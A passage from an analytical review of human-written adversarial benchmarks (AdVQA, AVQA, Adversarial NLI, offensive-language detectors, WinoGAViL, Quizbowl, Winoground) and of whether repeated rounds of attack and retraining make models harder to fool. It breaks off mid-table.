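(These figures do not quite agree with the overall scores. Weighted by the mix of questions in the test set, VisualBERT's come to about 35%, three points above its reported total. The broad pattern is more trustworthy than the decimals.)

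VisualBERT beat BERT by about seven points on number questions and by seven on "other" questions, such as those asking for an object or a colour, but trailed it by ten on yes/no questions. The image therefore helped somewhat, but the poor yes/no results hid this benefit.

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* shows that BERT did well on yes/no questions mainly by answering "no". It gave that answer to 66.6% of them, against 54.1% for VisualBERT, and "no" is correct for about two thirds. The attack itself probably caused this imbalance, because a yes/no question fools a model only when the correct answer is the opposite of the model's. If MoViE+MCAN tended to answer "yes", most of the questions that fooled it would have "no" as their correct answer. One such question is "Did someone else take this picture?", to which VisualBERT, ViLBERT and UniT all wrongly answered "yes". Any model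 with the same tendency is then at a disadvantage, and a model that answers "no" more often scores higher without understanding the questions any better.

On the remaining questions, BERT defaulted to stock answers. It answered "2" to 45.6% of the numerical questions. It usually answered "stop" when asked about a sign or writing, "New York" when asked for a city, "USA" when asked for a country, and "tennis racket" when asked what someone was holding.

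The researchers think BERT probably acquired these biases from its pretraining text. That is plausible for New York and the tennis racket, although BERT could also have learned the racket from VQA v2. It is less convincing for "no", since general text wouldn't indicate that "no" is the more common yes/no answer in a dataset collected later. The choice of checkpoints may have contributed, because picking the one with the best AdVQA validation score favours a version of BERT that happens to answer "no" often.

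The image-and-text models still performed poorly. On numerical questions, the strongest scored only 2.5 points higher than a program that always answers "2".

### What the workers asked about

The workers asked about numbers more often than the writers of VQA v2 did. Such questions make up 35.7% of AdVQA's test questions, compared with 12.3% of VQA v2's. The share of yes/no questions fell from 38.4% to 23.2%, presumably because a model can often guess the answer, and the share of all other types together fell from 49.3% to 41.1%.

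Most of the numerical questions are about counting. Nearly 28% of the validation questions begin with "how many", and nine of the fifteen most frequent questions ask for a count of people, chairs, pillows, ears, eyes or fingers. Three more ask for the time on a clock. It is striking that so many counting questions fooled MoViE, since the model was developed for counting. But their share doesn't measure how much of the model's weakness lies in counting, because these questions are quick to think of and easy for checkers to verify, which gave writers paid for each success good reason to keep asking them.

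Text in the image was another weak point. One question asks for the words on the side of a boat, and all ten people answered "sanssouci". When the researchers ran a text-recognition program on the validation images, its output contained the answer to 11.1% of the questions, allowing for one wrong character.

Sheng and colleagues attribute M4C's lead to its ability to read such text. The scores by question type only weakly support this. Compared with VisualBERT, M4C gained 7.9 points on yes/no questions but only about one point on numbers and less than half a point on the "other" questions, which include those that ask what a sign says. Most of its advantage came from questions that can be answered without copying text, though reading may help with a few of them ("Does the sign say stop?"). The researchers also gave M4C the same answer list as the other models, which may have prevented it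 from using what it read. Better evidence that reading helps comes from the version of M4C trained only on text-reading datasets. It was the only model in the study that scored higher on AdVQA than on VQA v2, though the difference was slight.

The answers are also more varied. In the validation set, 75.4% of the distinct answers occur only once, compared with 56.2% in VQA v2. Part of this difference probably comes from dataset size, since an answer has more chances to recur among a few hundred thousand questions than among 10,000. Stronger evidence is that 52.6% of AdVQA's distinct answers never appear in the VQA v2 training set, though most of these answers are rare. The models chose their answers from a fixed list, and a standard VQA v2 list covers 87.2% of the validation questions. A model with perfect understanding could have come close to the human score using that list, so vocabulary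 accounts for very little of the gap between models and humans.

Writers also had to be more specific. The average AdVQA question has 8.1 words, against 6.3 in VQA v2, often because the writer singles out one person or object. For a photograph of a cat, the VQA v2 question is "Does the cat look happy?" and VisualBERT, ViLBERT and UniT all correctly answer "no". The AdVQA question is "How many cartoon drawings are present on the cat's tie?" The correct answer is 4, but the models answered 1, 1 and 2. This question is about a small part of the picture that VQA v2's question writers had little reason to mention.

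The researchers classified the sample of 50 validation questions by hand according to the abilities they require, sometimes placing one question in several categories. They found that 17 required understanding position, 16 required reading or understanding text, 10 required recognising colours, and only one required counting. The counting figure can't be representative. If 28% of the questions begin with "how many", a random sample of 50 should contain about 14 of them, and the chance of drawing one or none is less than one in 100,000. Either the sample was not random or the researchers defined counting in an unusual way, so the other figures deserve some caution too.

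### Training on the fooling questions

Sheng and colleagues then trained two of the models further on the 10,000 validation questions. VisualBERT's score on the test set rose from 31.96% to 39.49%, and ViLBERT's from 32.01% to 38.11%. They took this as a sign that AdVQA has a different distribution of questions and answers from VQA v2.

Some of the gain may come from better guessing. On yes/no questions, which make up 23% of the test set, VisualBERT had scored 9.1 points below the strategy of always answering "no", so learning only to answer "no" to all of them would have raised its total by about 2 points. The total rose by 7.5 points, so the model must have learned something else, but a better idea of which numbers and colours are common could account for part of the rest. The paper does not break the gain down by question type. Training on fooling questions closed only about an eighth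 of the gap between VisualBERT and people. The test questions also came from the same writers' attacks on the same model, so this experiment does not show how VisualBERT would have fared against a fresh attack.

### Scores since 2021

Published AdVQA scores for later models are scattered, mostly across papers that use the dataset as one of several robustness tests. *Q: How to Specialize Large Vision-Language Models to Data-Scarce VQA Tasks?* (2023) had a model generate questions about unlabelled images and then trained it on them. The model's accuracy on AdVQA rose by 6 points, a relative improvement of 20%, which implies a final score of about 36%.

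*Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that were allowed to decline a question. BLIP, a model pretrained on more than 100 million image-text pairs, could answer 98% of the AdVQA validation questions with an error rate of 56%, so its accuracy on the full set was about 44%. BLIP was also bad at estimating its own reliability. To keep its error rate down to 20%, it could answer only 1% of the AdVQA questions, compared with 25% of those in OK-VQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge. This suggests that models have trouble detecting when fooling questions are hard.

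That study tested whether unreliable answers could be spotted by rephrasing each question and checking whether the model changed its answer. The method worked reasonably well on OK-VQA but did little on AdVQA. At a 30% error rate, it raised the share of AdVQA questions that BLIP could answer from 9% to at most 11%. When BLIP misunderstood one of these questions, it apparently often misunderstood the rephrased versions in the same way.

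The most detailed later results are for PaliGemma-3B, a small model from Google. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the 10,000 validation questions. It scored 30.46% without further training. Ordinary fine-tuning on VQA v2, with no fooling questions, raised this to 49.82%, and the best of several more careful fine-tuning methods reached 50.99%. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) introduced another method, which reached 51.41%.

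The models of 2021 had also trained on VQA v2 and scored about 30%, so the improvement must come from the newer model's design and pretraining. PaliGemma still scored about 37 points below people on AdVQA, although its 87.40% on VQA v2 was above the human score reported in 2021. Huang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on six datasets derived from VQA v2, including one with rephrased questions and one chosen to defeat known shortcuts. AdVQA was the hardest by a wide margin, with the next lowest score under ordinary fine-tuning being 69.36%.

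*Directional Gradient Projection* also measured how far each test set lies from the VQA v2 training data in the model's internal representation of images and questions. The average distance was 34.97 for AdVQA and 34.81 for VQA v2's own validation set, compared with 45.72 for TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images. AdVQA is therefore almost as close to the training data as the validation set is, although PaliGemma's accuracy on AdVQA is 36 points lower. This is some evidence against the idea that models fail on AdVQA because its questions are unlike those they trained on. However, the measure depends on the model's own representation, so it will miss what makes a question hard if that representation omits the detail needed to answer it.

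No AdVQA scores seem to have been published for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The 2021 results come from systems that are long out of date, and PaliGemma-3B was small even when it was new, so neither shows how a current model would do. Exact-match scoring would also complicate a new test. LLaVA-7B, a general-purpose model that Huang and colleagues also tried, scored 3.27% on a sample of VQA v2 before fine-tuning and 72.49% afterwards. Most of that gain probably came from learning to reply in a word or two.

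## Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Sheng and colleagues collected AdVQA against a single fixed model. Other projects train the model on the examples that fooled it and then ask workers to attack it again. If the model learns from its mistakes, each round of attacks should be harder than the last. That happened in several text-only projects but not in AVQA, a dataset of questions about images.

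### The loop in Adversarial NLI

The best-known version of the procedure comes from Adversarial NLI, in which workers wrote statements about a short passage. Nie and colleagues call it HAMLET, for "human-and-model-in-the-loop enabled training". Each round has four steps:

1. Writers try to fool the current model.
2. Other people check the apparent successes.
3. The researchers divide the results into training, development and test sets. The test set holds only confirmed failures of the model, but the training set also includes attempts that the model got right.
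4. They train a new model on all the examples collected so far, together with older datasets, and give writers a fresh set of passages.

Some writers contributed only to the test sets, so the researchers could check whether a model was merely learning the habits of particular writers.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
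| Validated error rate (%) | 18.33 | 8.07 | 8.60 | 6.92 |
| Mean tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per confirmed success | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

The validated error rate more than halved after the first round, but the researchers had made other changes besides retraining. They replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger language model, and added another dataset to its training. They also trained several copies of the new model and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. They raised the limit on tries from five to ten, which probably lowered the writers' success rate by itself, since they now made more attempts on the passages they found hard.

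Rounds 2 and 3 are easier to compare because the type of model and the limit on tries stayed the same. Round 3 added passages from news, fiction and other sources, so the fairest comparison uses only the Wikipedia passages. On these, the error rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%, about a seventh. Retraining seems to have made the models harder to fool, but by much less than the drop after round 1 suggests.

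Most of BERT's improvement on the round 3 test set came from training on examples from that round. Writers attacked BERT only in round 1, so the later test sets were not chosen to defeat it. Before training on data from any of the rounds, BERT scored 28.8% on the round 3 test set, where guessing would score 33%. Adding the data from rounds 1 and 2 raised its score to 33.4%, and adding the round 3 data raised it to 46.1%.

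Some of it may also have come from shortcuts. RoBERTa, trained on all the data, scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. A version that received the statement without the passage scored 46.3% and 42.8%. But RoBERTa also learned something more general from the data. Its accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6% when Nie and colleagues added the three rounds to its training.

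### Three rounds of questions about images

Workers had already used model feedback to write test items for at least one grounded task. In *What is More Likely to Happen Next?* (2020), a model must choose the more likely of two continuations of a video clip with dialogue. The best model chose correctly 67.46% of the time, compared with 90.5% for people.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, applied the full loop to visual question answering. Over three rounds, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk asked 243,000 questions about 37,900 images, and 177,200 of these questions went into the AVQA dataset. (The paper's text gives some counts that differ from its main table of statistics, which is the source of the figures below.)

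A worker saw an image and typed a question, which the system sent at random to LXMERT, UNITER-base or UNITER-large, three models pretrained on images paired with text. LXMERT first processes the image and the text separately, while the UNITER models process them together from the start. The researchers used a mix of models so that the questions would not depend on the weaknesses of a single design.

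The worker then marked the model's answer as "definitely correct", "definitely wrong" or "not sure". Only "definitely wrong" counted as a success, and the worker then had to supply the correct answer. Otherwise the worker wrote another question, up to five in total. Three workers did this for each image.

Nine other workers answered each question that had apparently fooled the model, and said how confident they were. If more than three of them gave the model's answer, the attack counted as a failure. The researchers also discarded questions on which these workers did not agree at all.

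This check is looser than the one for AdVQA, where people judged directly whether the model was wrong. In AVQA, a question could count as a success even if three of the nine answerers agreed with the model, which is enough for full credit under the VQA scoring rule. The attacked models score well above zero on the final test set partly for this reason, and partly because a question had to fool only one of the three models.

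In the first two rounds, the images came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. The third round added film frames and pictures that Reddit users had posted. The researchers avoided COCO because the models had trained on its images. Before round 2, they retrained all three models with the round 1 data added, and before round 3 they added the round 2 data as well.

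### Attacks that did not get harder

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 93,100 | 70,400 | 79,500 |
| Errors reported by writers (%) | 48.9 | 56.1 | 50.7 |
| Validated error rate (%) | 35.2 | 49.0 | 34.4 |
| Mean tries | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Seconds per confirmed success | 71.0 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Human score on the test questions (%) | 75.1 | 78.8 | 81.2 |

The first-round error rate of 35.2% is very close to the 36.17% that Sheng and colleagues found for AdVQA, with a different model and different images. After two rounds of retraining, the error rate was almost unchanged at 34.4%. The median number of tries was one in every round, and workers needed less time per success in the later rounds than in the first.

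The 49.0% for round 2 is probably too high. Li and colleagues put 30% of the confirmed questions in the test set, and the sizes of the three test sets imply error rates of about 36%, 39% and 34%. These match the table for rounds 1 and 3 but not round 2. Even at 39%, the retrained models would have been no harder to fool than the originals.

The published average number of tries is also doubtful. With three workers per image, the totals for questions and images work out to about 2.3 questions per worker per image in round 1, 1.8 in round 2 and 2.4 in round 3. The published averages may cover only the successful attempts. Either way, the number of tries did not rise nearly as much as in Adversarial NLI, where it went from 3.4 to 6.4.

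Workers don't seem to have kept up their success rate by asking vaguer questions, since people agreed more on the answers in later rounds. In their supplement, Li and colleagues scored one person's answer against the other nine and repeated this ten times. Agreement rose from 75.1% in round 1 to 81.2% in round 3.

### What the models learned

Li and colleagues tested each model after every stage of retraining. The table shows UNITER-base's percentage accuracy. "Ordinary data" means VQA v2 and a second conventional set of questions about images.

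| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | All of AVQA | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 17.91 | 18.55 | 20.17 | 18.81 | 72.70 |
| + round 1 | 22.94 | 17.36 | 20.61 | 20.47 | 72.98 |
| + rounds 1 and 2 | 24.76 | 23.86 | 18.73 | 22.62 | 72.75 |
| + all three rounds | 24.93 | 23.92 | 23.27 | 24.10 | 72.66 |

Training on all three rounds raised the score on AVQA from 18.81% to 24.10%, still 54 points below the human score of 78.15%. UNITER-large did only slightly better, rising from 20.55% to 24.78%. The smaller version of VILLA had the highest score in the study, 26.08%. A perfect model limited to the VQA v2 answer list could have scored about 79%.

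In the table, UNITER-base does worse on the next round's questions after training on new data because of how those questions were collected. Its score on round 2 fell from 18.55% to 17.36% after it trained on round 1, and its score on round 3 fell from 20.61% to 18.73% after it trained on round 2. In round 2, workers attacked models that had trained on round 1, and the test set contains only the questions that fooled those models, so a model trained on round 1 is bound to do badly on it.

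The four models that the workers never attacked offer a fairer comparison. They were an older model called BUTD, two versions of VILLA, and ClipBERT, which learns directly from the pixels. Training on earlier rounds helped them very little with the next set of attacks. Training on round 1 raised their scores on round 2 by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and training on rounds 1 and 2 raised their scores on round 3 by 0.2 to 1.1 points.

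Better guessing explains part of the improvement within each round. When the researchers blanked out the images, training on AVQA still raised UNITER-base's score by about 2.4 points, nearly half of the 5.3-point gain with images. On round 3, the fully trained model got almost no benefit from the images, scoring 23.27% with them and 22.81% without them.

More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Adding the questions that the models had answered correctly almost doubled the AVQA training data but raised UNITER-base's validation score by at most 1.2 points in any round. Leaving out the ordinary data raised the AVQA test scores by about a point but cut the VQA v2 score from 72.7% to 60.0%.

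The effects on other robustness tests were also small. Accuracy on rephrased questions rose from 64.56% to 65.42%. On two tests that combine or negate yes/no questions, it rose from 54.54% to 55.10% and from 50.00% to 51.36%. Consistency between answers to a reasoning question and to simpler questions about the same image improved by 1.1 points. Two sets of edited images tested how often answers changed wrongly or when they should not have changed at all. That rate fell from 39.97 to 38.40 on one set and barely moved on the other. All six measures improved or held steady, so the data did not harm the model, but a model that had learned to count or to reason about relations should have gained more.

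### How the workers' questions changed

Li and colleagues classified 300 random questions from each round by hand to see how the attacks developed. A question could belong to several categories. The table shows the percentage of questions in some of the larger categories.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 23.3 | 30.0 | 35.3 |
| Relations between objects | 8.3 | 27.7 | 28.3 |
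| Common sense | 17.3 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Small objects | 13.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 |
| Reading text | 10.7 | 22.7 | 13.0 |

The rise in counting is too large to be due to chance. In a separate tally of all the confirmed questions, the share of numerical answers also rose, from 23.4% to 29.9% and then 35.6%. The counting questions also became harder, as more of them were about small or partly hidden objects. Some required outside knowledge too. For example, answering "How many natural satellites are in the sky?" requires knowing that the moon is a natural satellite.

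Counting questions made up a growing share of the successes, which suggests that retraining did not teach the models to count much better. If it had, these questions should have stopped fooling them, and the share should have fallen. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the share could also have grown if workers tried counting questions more often, even while a smaller fraction of those questions succeeded.

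Questions about relations increased even more, from 8.3% to 27.7% in a single round. Workers in the later rounds often identified an object by describing where it was or what it was next to, as the AdVQA writers did when they asked about the drawings on a cat's tie. A model can get such a question wrong by picking the wrong object or by making a mistake about the right one.

### Why retraining did not protect the models

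Li and colleagues suspect that the workers learned to find the models' weaknesses faster than retraining repaired them. The shorter times and the shift towards difficult questions fit this explanation. But nobody in the later rounds attacked the original models, so there is no direct measure of how much the workers had improved. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence against a large practice effect in a text-only task. Over twenty rounds of natural language inference, workers' success rate stayed roughly flat against a fixed model and fell against an updated one.

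The test scores more strongly support the idea that the models learned little from the data. If a model scores only 24% after training on 142,100 questions, workers can keep fooling it without becoming more skilled. The models may have learned little partly because visual question answering has so many possible answers. A model for natural language inference chooses among three labels, while one trained on VQA v2 chooses among more than 3,000 answers, and a few extra examples of each can't teach it much.

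The way these models receive images may be another reason. LXMERT and UNITER work from the output of a separate object detector, which describes regions of the picture numerically. If that description leaves out the letters on a small sign, no amount of training on questions can recover them. The detector is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because ClipBERT can adjust how it processes the pixels and still finished at 24.35%, about the same as the others.

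The model designs also stayed the same throughout AVQA, whereas Nie and colleagues brought in a stronger model after their first round. This difference may explain much of the contrast between the two projects. When Nie and colleagues kept the same type of model, retraining reduced the error rate by only about a seventh on comparable passages. An effect of that size would have lowered AVQA's 35.2% to about 30%, and a small improvement in the workers' tactics could have hidden it.

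Changes in the images can't easily explain why round 2 was no harder than round 1, because both rounds used Conceptual Captions. The samples differed somewhat, with more abstract pictures and more visible text in round 2. In round 3 the new image sources probably made the models look better than they were. UNITER-base, trained only on ordinary data, scored 23.34% on the questions about film frames and 19.59% on those about Reddit pictures. Li and colleagues think the film frames were easier because they mostly show people, as many COCO images do. If so, easier images caused some of the fall in the error rate from round 2 to round 3, and retraining helped even less than it appeared to.

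The best-supported explanation is that the models failed to learn from the data. The workers' growing skill may also have contributed, but showing this would have required a group of workers to attack the original models in each round.

### Offensive language, where the attacks did get harder

Work on dialogue safety comes close to providing that missing comparison. When Dinan and colleagues had crowdworkers attack their detector of offensive messages, the average score fell from 4.56 out of five in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. Each round added only 1,000 offensive messages to the training data.

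From round 2 onwards, a message had to fool both the original detector and the latest one. The rule itself barely lowered the scores, because fewer than 1% of the messages in rounds 2 and 3 got past the latest detector but not the original.

Both detectors classified every message, so the workers' progress can be measured separately from the model's. The original detector passed 74.3% of messages as safe in round 1, 75.8% in round 2 and 83.2% in round 3. The current detector passed 74.3%, 31.7% and 19.1%. So the workers got somewhat better at fooling an unchanged model, but retraining improved the detector far more. The comparison is imperfect because people writing for the newer detector avoided the obvious words that the original could catch. The workers also decided for themselves what was offensive, so these figures aren't validated error rates.

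In a fourth round, workers attacked the best detector by adding a reply to an existing conversation, and their average score went back up to 2.89. In one conversation, a person says that they love to read, and the worker replies "reading the menu doesnt count". The reply is insulting only in light of the earlier remark, and the detector had learned from single messages. Retraining also made the detector worse on the original collection of Wikipedia comments. Its F1 score, which combines the share of offensive comments it catches with the share of its warnings that are right, fell from 83.3 to 78.0 over the three rounds.

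Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, found a similar decline in successful attacks on a hate-speech detector. They employed 20 trained annotators and ran four rounds of about 10,000 entries each. All the models were RoBERTa, so the decline did not come from switching to a stronger type of model. On HateCheck, a separate set of hate-speech tests, accuracy rose from 60% with the first model to 95% with the last.

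In round 2, some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators found a weakness in the model and exploited it by reusing one sentence pattern, changing only the group that the sentence insulted. The next model can learn such examples easily, but it learns little else from them. Vidgen and colleagues banned these templates and, in the last two rounds, asked annotators to take ideas from real hateful content online. They also found that the model did much worse on examples from annotators whose work was not in its training data, which means that it had partly learned individual writing habits.

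Offensive-language detection may suit this method because the task is a single yes/no decision and the first detectors made crude mistakes. Very few of the messages that fooled Dinan and colleagues' original detector contained profanity, compared with 18.2% of the offensive messages that people wrote without trying to fool a model. A detector that relies heavily on swear words can improve a lot after training on 1,000 insults that contain none. No equally simple correction would enable a model to count small objects and read signs.

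### A theory of when progress stalls

Even if each round does teach the model something, the improvement may not continue. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, analyse the loop mathematically. They start with a distribution *D*, which represents all the cases a model should be able to handle, and an initial dataset *D*₀. Each round then has three steps:

1. Developers train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε.
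2. Workers return a representative sample of all the cases in *D* that this model gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these failures with *D*₀ and the failures from earlier rounds to make the next dataset.

At the end, the models from all the rounds vote on each case, and the majority answer is the final prediction.

If training were perfect (ε = 0), three rounds would be enough. No model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so at most one of the three could be wrong about any case, and the other two would outvote it.

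With imperfect training, three rounds still help. Suppose *D*₀ closely resembles *D*. The first model is wrong on at most a share ε of all cases. Those failures make up half of the second model's training data, so the second model can get at most 2ε of them wrong without exceeding its overall limit. The two models are therefore wrong together on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 3ε² for the first and third models and 6ε² for the second and third. The vote can fail only where at least two models are wrong, so its error rate is at most

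2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε².

If ε is 5%, the vote is wrong on at most 2.75% of cases.

The negative result is that further rounds may not reduce the error below the order of ε². Suppose again that ε is 5%, that every model is wrong on 2.5% of all cases, and that one in 40 of those errors is the same in every round. When workers report the errors, the shared ones make up only 2.5% of their examples. The next model can get all of them wrong and still stay within its 5% error limit, so the process doesn't force it to learn them. Every model then fails on the same 0.06% of cases, and voting among the models can't correct those errors.

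Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data or the votes, there are situations in which the final error rate is at least ε²/8. They conclude that going beyond three rounds has no provable benefit. This result concerns the worst case, and a real project could keep improving after three rounds without contradicting it. With ε at 5%, the error rate is guaranteed to be at most 2.75% after three rounds, while the lower limit is about 0.03%.

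Wrong labels make the problem worse. If a share of *D* larger than ε has random labels, no model can learn those cases. Workers keep collecting them as failures, and they soon make up a substantial part of the data. A later model may then do badly on ordinary cases. This is another reason to check fooling sentences carefully.

A more elaborate design does better in theory. The organisers run a three-round loop, combine its models by a vote, and treat the combined model as a single participant in a larger three-round loop. The error then falls to the order of ε³, but the project needs nine successive rounds of human work, which few organisers are likely to want. *NaturalBench* (2024), a later set of questions about images, already counts the effort of training people to fool a model as a drawback of AdVQA and AVQA. It instead draws its questions semi-automatically from existing collections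 of images and captions, without targeting any one model.

To test whether the worst case is realistic, Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop on an image dataset and a natural language inference dataset. They used small models and kept only examples that one such model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. No people took part, and in each round the program gave more weight to the examples that the latest model got wrong. Over 100 runs on images and 50 on text, the average error rate of the vote levelled off above zero. Runs in which the models' shared errors resembled the worst case in the proof tended to end with higher error rates.

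In most respects the theory assumes better conditions for the loop than real projects have. Real workers return the failures they can think of, not a representative sample, which is why AVQA has so many counting questions. The theory also leaves out the problems of small samples, and it scores a vote among all the models, while most projects use only the latest one.

Shirali and colleagues present their result as an explanation for the bottlenecks in real projects, but it doesn't fit AVQA well. Their theory assumes that a model can learn the examples workers give it, up to a small error, and that progress stalls later because rare mistakes go undetected. AVQA stalled at the first step, where the model is supposed to learn from its failures. After training on all three rounds, UNITER-base earned only about 24% of the available credit on new questions from those rounds. It hadn't forgotten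 the earlier data either, since its score on round 1 stayed at about 25% as later data was added.

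## Hard sentences written by game players and experts

AdVQA's bonuses gave its writers a reason to keep asking counting questions. Other projects rewarded their writers differently or recruited people who knew more about language or the subject. Their test items call for quite different abilities.

### Fooling a model with a single word

Bitton, Bitton-Guetta and colleagues (2022), in *WinoGAViL*, adapted the card game Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue and others guess which cards it refers to. Their version uses pictures and adds a model as an opponent. A round has three steps:

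1. A player called the spymaster sees 5, 6, 10 or 12 pictures, types a one-word cue and marks the two to five pictures that go with it.
2. A small version of CLIP picks the same number of pictures. CLIP turns texts and images into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are.
3. Three other players, who know only the cue and how many pictures to find, make their own choices.

Each guess gets a Jaccard index, or intersection over union, which is the number of pictures shared with the spymaster's selection divided by the number of different pictures in the two selections combined. In one round, the spymaster chose three pictures for "pogonophile", a lover of beards. CLIP picked one of them, a bison, and two wrong ones. The two selections shared one picture out of five, so CLIP scored 20% and the spymaster scored the remaining 80% for fooling it. All three people found the right pictures.

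Spymasters earned a bonus only if the three people averaged at least 80%. The bonus then rose from 3 cents for a fooling score of 50% to 27 cents for 80% or more. A single mistake could rule out the bonus. If a cue goes with two pictures and one of the three people gets one of them wrong, the average is (100 + 100 + 33) / 3, or 78%. Spymasters therefore earned no bonus for an obscure cue, however badly CLIP did on it. AdVQA's checkers only judged an answer that was already on the screen, but here the other players had to solve the item themselves.

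Spymasters had one try at each cue, so they couldn't keep adjusting it until CLIP failed. Bitton and colleagues also selected items by the human score alone, whether or not CLIP had solved them. Of 5,982 items, 3,568 reached the 80% threshold and went into the dataset. The table gives average Jaccard scores, as percentages, for some of the models and for people who had not played the game.

| | Game, 10 or 12 pictures | Game, 5 or 6 pictures | Word associations, 5 or 6 pictures |
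|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (RN50), the opponent in the game | 35 | 50 | 73 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 40 | 53 | 74 |
| X-VLM | 46 | 53 | 68 |
| ViLT | 52 | 55 | 59 |
| People | 90 | 92 | 95 |

The models did only moderately better than chance in the game with five or six pictures, where random guessing would score 34% to 38%. With ten or twelve pictures, random guessing would score 17% to 24%.

For the last column, the researchers built a comparison set from an existing collection of word associations, such as "stork" with "bird" and "baby". Nobody had written these to fool a model, and most models did much better on them. But the reward may not explain the whole difference, because the spymasters also started from pictures, while the word associations came from text alone.

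Part of the difficulty seems specific to CLIP. With five or six pictures, the five models built on CLIP scored 19 to 23 points lower on the game's cues than on the word associations, while X-VLM scored 15 points lower and ViLT only 4. At least one player deliberately exploited CLIP's quirks, sometimes dropping a good cue for a "performance" cue such as "male" or "human", which people found easy but CLIP almost always got wrong. Another player found that general knowledge was little use against the model and turned to abstract or metaphorical links.

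In a sample of 935 pairs of cue and picture from the game, only 25 involved counting, probably because a cue was a single word. In 379 pairs, the cue referred to an inconspicuous detail. People got 93% of these right, while a version of CLIP got 36%. CLIP's accuracy was 75% when the cue named the most prominent thing in the picture.

A text-only model given automatic captions instead of the pictures scored 55% on the smaller sets, the same as ViLT, and 47% on the larger ones. The difficulty therefore seems to lie more in making the association than in recognising what the picture shows.

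### Competing to train the better dragon

Writers can have a reason to avoid easy examples even when nobody pays them to fool a model. In *Mastering the Dungeon*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) had workers train a dragon to obey commands in a text adventure game. The commands refer to the game's small world of locations, characters and objects. A worker carried out up to four actions and then typed a command that should produce them. For example, "disarm the troll then hit it" means taking the troll's rusty sword and then hitting the troll.

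Thirty workers took part in each of five rounds. At the end of a round, the researchers trained a separate model for each worker on that worker's new examples plus the shared training data from earlier rounds. They then tested it on the other 29 workers' new examples and on a shared test set. Worker *i*'s score was

*S*ᵢ = [*m* · Σ *A*ᵢⱼ + *T* · *A*ᵢ] / [(*N* − 1)*m* + *T*].

*A*ᵢⱼ is the accuracy of worker *i*'s model on worker *j*'s examples, and the sum runs over all the other workers. *A*ᵢ is the same model's accuracy on the shared test set of *T* examples. *N* is the number of workers, and *m* is the number of examples in the smallest set written by any worker, used so that nobody gains influence by writing more examples. The highest-scoring workers won a bonus, and everyone's examples went into the shared data for the next round.

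Workers' main incentive to write hard examples was to improve their own models. These models already had the training examples from earlier rounds, so one more easy example would barely help. Workers could tell which examples were easy because they saw whether the previous round's model got each one right. An easy example also helped rivals, whose models were tested on it, but only slightly, because one worker's examples counted for at most 1/29 (about 3.4%) of a rival's score.

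The same scoring discourages examples that are too hard, because training on an eccentric command does little to help a worker's model with other people's commands. Wrong labels lower a worker's score for the same reason, so the scoring partly replaces the checkers used in other projects.

Yang and colleagues also paid workers the same total amount to write examples in the usual way, at a fixed price each. Their best type of model carried out 33.4% of the test commands correctly after training on these examples, and 41.8% after training on examples from the competition. Most of the gain remained when workers competed without seeing the model's answers and each wrote exactly ten examples per round, which gave 38.6%. Showing workers the answers raised this to 40.2%, and letting them write as many examples as they could in 40 minutes raised it to 41.8%.

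These figures overstate the competition's advantage because much of the test set came from it. The ten-example competition with feedback led by only 1.7 points on test commands from the fixed-price workers, and by 2.9 points on commands from a pilot study in which workers described random sequences of actions. The competition helped most with long commands. Accuracy on four-action commands was 22.6% with the full competition's data and 9.4% with the fixed-price data, which did slightly better on single-action commands.

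### Trivia writers who saw the model's clues

Expert writers can also make good use of a model's feedback. For *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace and colleagues recruited 115 writers from the community around Quizbowl, a contest in which players interrupt a paragraph of clues as soon as they know the answer. As a writer typed, the screen listed the model's five best guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced the model. Someone writing about Brahms might see that the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" revealed the answer, and translate it into German. In a sample of 100 of the 1,213 questions, 38% paraphrased a familiar clue and 25% required several steps of reasoning. Questions written against a search-based system also fooled neural networks, including one that no writer had targeted, whose accuracy fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on these. But questions written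 against a neural network did little to fool the search-based system, so the highlighting sometimes led writers to exploit weaknesses particular to one type of model. In a live match on the questions written against the search-based system, a human team beat the best Quizbowl program 300 to 30. The same program had beaten a comparable team 475 to 200 on ordinary questions.

### Winoground: the same words in a different order

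Four experts in linguistics and in image-and-language research wrote the captions for *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions. The two captions contain exactly the same words or word parts in a different order, unlike many of the rewrites in Ref-Adv (2020), and each fits one photograph better than the other. One pair is "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug".

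The experts wrote the captions and searched a commercial photo library for matching images. Their instructions were to be as creative as possible, and fooling a particular model was not part of the task. (Some later expert-written exams do drop questions that models answer correctly.)

A model gives every combination of caption and photograph a score for how well they match. Suppose it gives these:

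| | Photograph 1 (mug in grass) | Photograph 2 (grass in mug) |
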